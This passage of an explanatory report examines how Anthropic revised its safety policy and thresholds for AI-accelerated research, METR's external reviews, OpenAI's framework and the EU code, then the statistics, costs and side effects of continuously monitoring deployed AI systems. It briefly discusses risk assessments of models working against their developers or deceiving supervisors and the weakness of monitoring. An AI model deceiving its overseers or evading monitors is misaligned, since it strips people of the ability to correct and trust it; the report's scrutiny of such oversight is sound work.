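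Anthropic also had practical reasons. It found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid, and that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a safety margin should be. These are good reasons for changing tests and safeguards as knowledge improves, but not for dropping the promise to pause. The case for dropping it rests entirely on the argument about competition, which has some force. But a company can make that argument for as long as it has a rival, and each rival can make it about Anthropic.

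### Relaxing a standard as it starts to bind

Critics mainly object that a company that writes its own standard can loosen it just when it would become burdensome. A change Anthropic made in May 2025 shows why this is hard to rule out. The company narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that very few employees could do this, so they hardly affected the risk, which came mainly from large numbers of users. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the third-level standard. Anthropic's argument may have been right, but the company didn't need outside approval to make the change. A device maker with an FDA-authorised change control plan must ask the agency before significantly changing the plan.

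The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often. In February 2026 Anthropic set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July, a model could reach it in either of two ways:

- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic could "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate, with AI's own contribution to research as a plausible major cause and further acceleration likely.

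The old wording measured progress against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Under the new wording, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. If progress averaged 10 points a year between 2018 and 2024 but reached 14 in its fastest sustained stretch, the old wording would require 20 points a year and the new one at least 28. But the new wording also lets the company act on an expected acceleration before it happens.

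The July revision also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen from 10 points a year to 5 but AI tools keep it at 10, the tools have doubled the pace, but overall progress has not accelerated. This rule fits Anthropic's stated purpose of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement. But it took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that the August risk report covers, so the company was redefining the threshold while preparing to report on it. The clarification probably did not decide the outcome, since outside reviewers later found that overall progress had sped up.

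Some critics issued a joint statement on 18 November 2026, organised by the Center for AI Safety. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision on pauses. The Next Web reports that the signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

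GovAI is more sympathetic because it considers honesty about what a company will do better than commitments the company would not keep. However, it notes that the policy still relies on self-reporting and that other developers may use the change as an excuse. Critics can at least trace Anthropic's revisions, because the company has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

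### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the first report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

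The August report dealt with a different danger, that a model might work against its developers. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR staff examined Anthropic's argument. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

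An assurance based on a model's limited abilities stops being valid as models improve. If the next model is much better at deceiving its supervisors, the conclusion about the July models no longer applies, even if every safeguard works as before. A risk report published every three to six months could therefore be out of date well before the next one appears. Anthropic's duty to analyse much more capable models between reports matters for this reason.

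Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither and prompted only minor wording changes, but the reviewers were not fully independent because the company could have blocked their work.

### A speed-up of about two

METR then examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks, METR studied performance data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current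 acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Many of the tasks have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Data on unreleased models also made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

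According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable when developers are competing, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence and must rely on METR's judgement. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

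METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

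### When a forecast meets the threshold

On 10 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic amended its investor filing to say that it had met the threshold. The previous amendment had said it might do so imminently. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the new amendment based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, had said that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

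A threshold that includes expected progress has a clear advantage when safeguards take months to build. If Anthropic first had to observe doubled progress over a long period, its models might already be dangerous by the time it started work on stronger security.

The drawback is that the date depends on the forecaster. According to Mowshowitz, METR's overall range for the speed-up was about 1.3 to 3. If the uncertainty is symmetrical in ratio terms, the chance that the true figure is above two is just under one half. That evidence is not enough to prove either that the threshold has been crossed or that it has not, so the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2024 wording put the burden on the company, which had to show that its models were far enough from the threshold. Under the current wording, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is. Ajeya Cotra,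 who works at METR, read the same policy alongside METR's assessment and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

A forecast is also hard to prove wrong. If progress slows in 2027, Anthropic can say its expectation was reasonable at the time, and it could have said the same if it had declined to make the determination in November. The company could make such forecasts easier to judge by publishing a number and a date, such as the level it expects its models to reach on a named index by next June, and then reporting the result.

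Meeting the threshold makes the models "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy, so a risk report that covers them needs a full external review if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its own AI development at this level. Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop, and its promises to delay apply only if one of the conditions about competitors is also met.

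Even so, Anthropic slowed down. On 30 November its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for going more slowly and proposes a law to set speed limits. News reports described Anthropic's own steps differently. Lotz reported a delay in training (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026), while Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Parekh reported that the training delay was at least six weeks, from November to January (*AI*, 2026).

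Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days.

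These steps show that a company without a binding promise to pause may choose to slow down. But on 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, which did not yet include the waiting period. The company describes the wait as an experiment and could end it without revising the policy.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the EU code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the highest threshold for self-improving AI much higher than Anthropic's. A model reaches it if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's response is also stricter, because it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic responds to a doubling of speed with reviews and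 extra security. OpenAI's fixed 2024 baseline is harder to redefine without anyone noticing.

OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Both companies thus let their standards depend on what competitors do.

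The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds duties that the companies did not write alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's obligations for the most capable models, which are separate from the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Each signatory must have a safety framework and reassess it at least once a year, or sooner if it has grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points set in advance, such as a given amount of training compute.

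Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and update it when something undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable. They must update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. Anthropic's own policy already calls for risk reports at least that often, so the timetable adds little for the company.

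The code makes more difference when a company changes its standard. The company must explain the change and send the new framework, unredacted, to the AI Office within five business days. But the company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code contains no figure that an official could use to challenge a revised threshold as too lenient.

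## Running continuous validation: statistics, costs and side effects

A monitor that checks whether a deployed AI system still meets its standard can raise a false alarm, by reporting a decline that has not happened, or miss a real decline. More labelled cases (those with known ground truth) reduce both errors, but in medicine obtaining them is often the most expensive part of the work.

### How many cases a monitor needs

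Suppose a hospital accepted software that reads scans with 90% accuracy and wants to know whether accuracy has since fallen to 85%. It picks recent scans at random, asks experts to label them, and raises an alarm if the software's score is below a cut-off. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of an alarm if accuracy is still 90%. It wants an 80% chance of an alarm if accuracy really has fallen to 85%, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of labelled cases it needs is

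n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

Here p₀ is the original accuracy and p₁ the lower one. 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives ((0.494 + 0.301)/0.05)², or about 250.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labelled cases needed | Total cases needed to test a group that makes up 5% of them |
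|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 70 | about 1,400 |
| 85% | about 250 | about 5,000 |
| 88% | about 1,500 | about 30,000 |
| 89% | about 5,700 | about 114,000 |

Small declines take many cases to detect, because halving the size of the decline roughly quadruples the number needed. Even a large decline is hard to detect if it affects only a small group. If the hospital knows which patients belong to the group, it can label only their 250 scans, but it still has to wait until it has scanned about 5,000 patients. Rare failures, such as fatal crashes, take far more data to detect than any row of the table shows.

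The formula assumes the original 90% is exact. If that figure is an estimate and the hospital compares an old sample with a new one, each sample needs about 540 cases.

### Testing every month

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to each test, so the chance of at least one rises with the number of tests. If the software stays at 90% and the hospital runs twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly tests it is 93%.

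The hospital could divide the 5% among the twelve tests, allowing each about 0.4%. To keep the same power, it would then have to label about 480 scans a month instead of 250.

Control charts, which factories have used since the 1920s, are another remedy. The simplest kind plots each month's score against a fixed limit. With 250 scans a month, the hospital might investigate any score of 84.4% or lower, a limit that would cause a false alarm in about 4% of years. But this method uses only the current month's score, so it would take seven or eight months on average to detect a fall to 87%.

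A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small shortfalls. Each month, if the score is below 87.5%, halfway between 90% and 85%, the hospital adds the difference in percentage points to a running total. If the score is above 87.5%, the hospital subtracts the difference, but the total never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds 3.

| Month | Score | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
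| 1 | 86.0% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 86.8% | +0.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 86.0% | +1.5 | 3.7 (alarm) |

None of these scores would have triggered the simpler chart. The CUSUM gives a false alarm in about 5% of years and detects a fall to 87% in under five months on average.

Sequential tests let the hospital check accuracy after every case. It starts a running figure at 1, then multiplies it by 1.5 (0.15/0.10) after each error and by 0.944 (0.85/0.90) after each correct answer. If accuracy stays at 90%, the figure has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the hospital checks. If accuracy is 85% from the start, the figure reaches 20 after about 250 cases on average.

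This test's weakness is that a good record delays the alarm. After 1,000 cases at 90% accuracy, the running figure is typically below one in 50,000. If accuracy then fell to 85%, the test would need about 1,100 more cases to detect it. The hospital can limit this delay by restarting the test regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. If one faulty scanner causes a run of mistakes, 250 scans provide less information than 250 scans with independent errors would.

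### The Basel traffic lights

Banks have dealt with the same trade-off for decades. Many use a risk model to estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published a method for checking these models in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The bank counts the days, out of 250 trading days, on which its loss exceeded the estimate. These days are called exceptions, and an accurate model should produce two or three.

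The current rules divide the results into a green zone (0 to 4 exceptions), an amber zone (5 to 9) and a red zone (10 or more). The table uses probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. "Coverage" is the true share of days on which losses stay within the model's estimate. It should be 99%.

| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
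| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models with 98% coverage, which underestimate losses twice as often as they should. With a cut-off of ten, they would reject almost no accurate models but accept 97% of models with 98% coverage. The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off keeps both error rates low.

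The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* multiplies the modelled capital requirement by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.7 to 1.92 in the amber zone and by 2 in the red zone, before other adjustments. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. If an accurate model has five exceptions by chance, the bank must therefore hold about 13% more capital, but it can keep using the model. A day also counts as an exception if the bank cannot calculate its loss or its estimate, so a bank cannot avoid an exception by failing to calculate them.

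The hospital could apply the same statistical rule to 250 scans. With an accepted accuracy of 90%, the amber zone would run from 33 to 43 errors and the red zone would start at 44. If accuracy fell to 85%, the result would be amber or red about 81% of the time. The hospital might label more scans and look for recent changes after an amber result, and suspend the software after a red one.

Banks have an advantage over hospitals because they know each day's loss almost immediately. But their losses tend to cluster in financial crises, so the 250 days are not fully independent.

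American regulators take a looser approach to models in general. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes sound practice as validating models (usually before first use), comparing their outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring them as conditions change. It sets no fixed interval for validation and is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks therefore have to decide for themselves how often to validate a chatbot.

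### When correct answers are late or missing

If correct answers take months to arrive, an organisation can monitor the system's inputs in the meantime. Changes in the inputs are a reason to investigate, but they do not prove that accuracy has fallen. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a change in the data and a loss of performance need separate statistical tests.

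The insurer that sorts emails with a language model shows why. After a flood, the share of emails about water damage might rise from 5% to 30%. If the model sorts these emails as accurately as the others, its overall accuracy does not change. Suppose instead that the insurer gives storm damage its own category. Customers write the same emails as before, so a test of the inputs detects no change, but the model puts many of them in the wrong category.

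At large volumes, statistical tests also flag changes that may not matter. If the insurer receives 100,000 emails a month and the share sent from phones rises from 50% to 51%, the difference is more than four standard errors, so a test will almost certainly flag it, even if it has no effect on sorting. An input monitor therefore needs a minimum size of change worth investigating, and someone has to find out which changes affect accuracy.

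Staff behaviour can provide other warning signs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that hospitals track how often clinicians override a system, along with alert rates, near misses and the time staff spend dealing with its output. Overrides may increase because the system has become worse or because new staff trust it less. A low override rate doesn't prove that the system is accurate, because busy staff may accept whatever it suggests.

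A second system can also check the first. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which uses a group of models to estimate how uncertain a brain-bleed detector's prediction is for each scan. It warns radiologists immediately, without waiting for a confirmed diagnosis. But models trained on similar scans may make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong answer.

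None of these signals replaces a random sample that people have labelled. The sample must include cases where the system raised no alarm, to reveal what it missed. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* proposes such a sample for software that drafts medical notes. A reviewer marks each factual statement as supported, unsupported or indeterminate, and the hospital calculates the unsupported share, leaving out the indeterminate statements. If 360 statements are supported, 20 are unsupported and 20 are indeterminate, that share is 5.3%. It would be 10% if all the indeterminate statements were wrong, so the hospital also needs to report the number of indeterminate statements.

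Labels can also mislead when staff act on the system's warnings, as happens with sepsis alarms.

### What monitoring costs and who pays

Experts' time accounts for most of the cost of evaluating medical imaging tools. *FLARE* (2026) prices a local evaluation at 25.49 Canadian dollars per case. A radiologist's 22 minutes of labelling account for $16.28 of this and a further review for $5.18, while running the model costs 27 cents. At that rate, 250 cases would cost about $6,400 and take 92 hours of labelling. Repeating this monthly would cost about $76,000 a year. The cost may be higher in many hospitals, because *FLARE* values a radiologist's time at only about $44 an hour, almost the same as an engineer's.

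Validation requires little computing by comparison. In *ReclAIm* (2025), running a medical imaging model on new data took an average of 17 seconds per monitoring cycle on a graphics processor.

The balance is different for AI agents, because code can often grade their work but each task may require many calls to an expensive model. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $1.84 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. Running those tests monthly would cost $9,600 a year, and running them nightly would cost $292,000.

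Newer models and longer tasks can cost more to test. *CLASHarness* (2026) reports spending $11,737 to test ten models on computer use, and estimates $3,003 for GPT-6 Astra alone, which was allowed twice as many steps as the others. For software tasks, *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a cost of more than $2,200 to run the most expensive model it lists through one benchmark once. Repeating that run after each of twelve changes would cost over $26,000. Testing only a sample of the tasks would reduce the cost but lose some accuracy.

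*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites an estimate that evaluation can take up 10% to 15% of an organisation's spending on deployed language models. This is only a rough guide, because the share depends on how many answers the organisation checks and who checks them. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), scoring guides written by clinicians cost about 1,000 times as much as those written by a model. Model-written guides allow far more testing, but clinicians still need to check that these guides reward the right things.

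Hospital monitoring budgets are harder to find. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, reviewed 23 records and found no cost estimate that other hospitals could reuse. Clinicians correct the output, IT staff maintain dashboards, managers run reviews and vendors make repairs. Because several departments share the cost, it may not appear in any one budget.

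In one case, Stanford staff spent 115 hours over eight to ten months auditing two models for fairness and reliability, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. IHI, an American organisation that works to improve health care, says most health systems do not yet have the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring.

*AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* notes that cost-effectiveness models often omit retraining and monitoring, so they may overstate the return on AI. *Paying for clinical AI* recommends that hospitals include the costs of validation, monitoring and oversight when they compare products, and recalculate the total as usage changes. A product with a low purchase price that needs a radiologist to label 250 scans a month may cost more overall than a higher-priced one whose vendor pays for independent checks.

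### Obstacles besides money

Money alone would not solve the problems practitioners described at NIST's workshops. Rao and colleagues group the general obstacles into five categories: trusted methods, transparency, the pace of change, incentives and resources.

Participants said they lacked agreed standards for monitoring and did not know which commercial tools anyone had assessed. Methods that work for one use may not suit another, which makes common tools hard to build. Organisations also struggle to observe what they need to measure, because suppliers keep details of their models secret, parts of a system may keep separate logs, and employees may use AI through personal accounts that their employer cannot monitor.

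Companies have little incentive to report their own incidents, and customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring. One participant complained that internal approval for a simple field study could take months, by which time a supplier may have replaced the model. Organisations also struggle to recruit experts, and without enough of them, they may not notice what they are failing to monitor.

Rao and colleagues also list obstacles to particular kinds of monitoring, including missing ground truth and difficulty setting a baseline. They did not rank the obstacles or measure how common each is, so the list is more useful for checking a monitoring plan than for deciding where to spend money first.

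### Side effects

Monitoring can produce more alarms than staff can investigate. A hospital that tests five measures on each of 40 models every month runs 200 tests. At a 5% false alarm rate, it can expect ten false alarms a month even if every model is working properly, and staff may start to ignore all alarms. Lowering the rate to 0.4% would reduce this to about one a month, but the hospital would then need nearly twice as many labelled cases to detect real declines as reliably. It could reserve the more sensitive tests for the models that could do the most harm.

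Asking users for feedback can fail in a similar way. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that people would ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

Continuous validation also reduces privacy, because investigators often need to see what people typed or which patients a system assessed. Removing names helps, but the times and details of someone's activities can still identify them. An organisation can also collect only totals or delete records quickly, but these measures make faults harder to trace, as Anthropic found in 2025.

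People may also try to improve a measure instead of achieving its purpose, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a company judges its customer service chatbot by how rarely it passes customers to staff, developers can improve the figure by making staff harder to reach. It would help to also measure how many customers' problems are solved, and to audit the chatbot occasionally on cases the developers have not seen. But these audits cost money, and developers learn what they contain if the auditors explain every failure. NIST's participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to measure things because data on them are easy to get.

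Frequent updates can make a system more accurate but harder to use. A radiologist who has learned that the software often mistakes old scars for tumours may keep dismissing those warnings after an update has fixed the fault. Changes can also make a system less accurate. Wang and Wang report that at UW Health, an American hospital group that used AI to draft notes from consultations, the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. Monitoring revealed the fall, and the group redesigned the template and gave staff more training. Releasing updates in batches, with notice and a trial with a few users, reduces disruption but leaves known faults in place for longer.

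Finally, a dashboard that shows no warnings can give false reassurance. Organisations can test their monitors by planting known errors, but a small test is weak evidence that a monitor works. *R-BED* calculates that if a monitoring drill succeeds ten times out of ten, the true success rate could still be as low as 69%. Planted errors also test a monitor only on faults that someone has thought of.

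Adding a second monitor helps less if both depend on the same data or supplier. Suppose one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%. If the failures are independent, both will fail 2% of the time, but if they have a common cause, both could fail as much as 10% of the time.

### How often to check

*R-BED*, a framework Vishal Srivastava published in November 2026, separates four activities that people often group as continuous monitoring. The table adds the main gap in each.

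| Activity | When it happens | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or permission expires | Whether the evidence is still current | A decline soon after the last review |
| Constant monitoring | Continuously to monthly, depending on risk | Whether a measure has crossed its limit | Anything nobody measures |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and monitors work when something fails | Faults that the test does not imitate |
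| Event trigger | After an incident, an update or another set event | Whether existing evidence still applies | Changes that nobody reports or detects |

A yearly review alone would leave a sudden fault in place for six months on average, if the fault could begin at any time. An event trigger is much faster when the organisation knows about the change, but it fails if a supplier alters a hosted model without notice. Constant monitoring can catch some of those changes if they affect something it measures.

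Operators cannot check a system's accuracy faster than they get correct answers to compare its outputs with. A clinic that labels 60 scans a month needs about four months to collect 250 labeled scans, so a daily accuracy figure would mostly reflect chance. The clinic can still check every day for missing inputs, crashes or a sudden change in the number of alerts.

*R-BED* suggests a schedule based mainly on how much harm a failure could do. For the highest-priority risks, it proposes daily signal checks, a weekly human review, a monthly retest of safeguards and permission to operate for no more than 90 days. For the lowest-priority risks, it proposes monthly signal checks, a yearly review and retest, and permission to operate for no more than a year. By the rule of three, a retest of 30 trials without a failure would show only that a safeguard fails less than about 10% of the time.

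*R-BED* has organisations record which components each piece of evidence depends on, to limit the cost of re-assessment. In its invented example, a customer service agent can issue refunds, and four sets of test results support its use. A major change to the model invalidates one set, requires a retest of another and a review of a third, and leaves the fourth unaffected. This would be cheaper than repeating all the tests, but it relies on staff knowing the dependencies. The method also has no rule for many small updates that add up to a large change.

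Nobody has yet tested whether the framework works. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses, including that independent testers find failures that a system's own team misses, and that organisations can keep the required records at an acceptable cost. Another is that allocating a limited monitoring budget by potential harm prevents more damage than spreading it evenly or focusing it on the most frequent failures. An organisation that adopts the schedule could help test the framework by recording how each fault was discovered, how long it had gone unnoticed and how much staff time the checks took.
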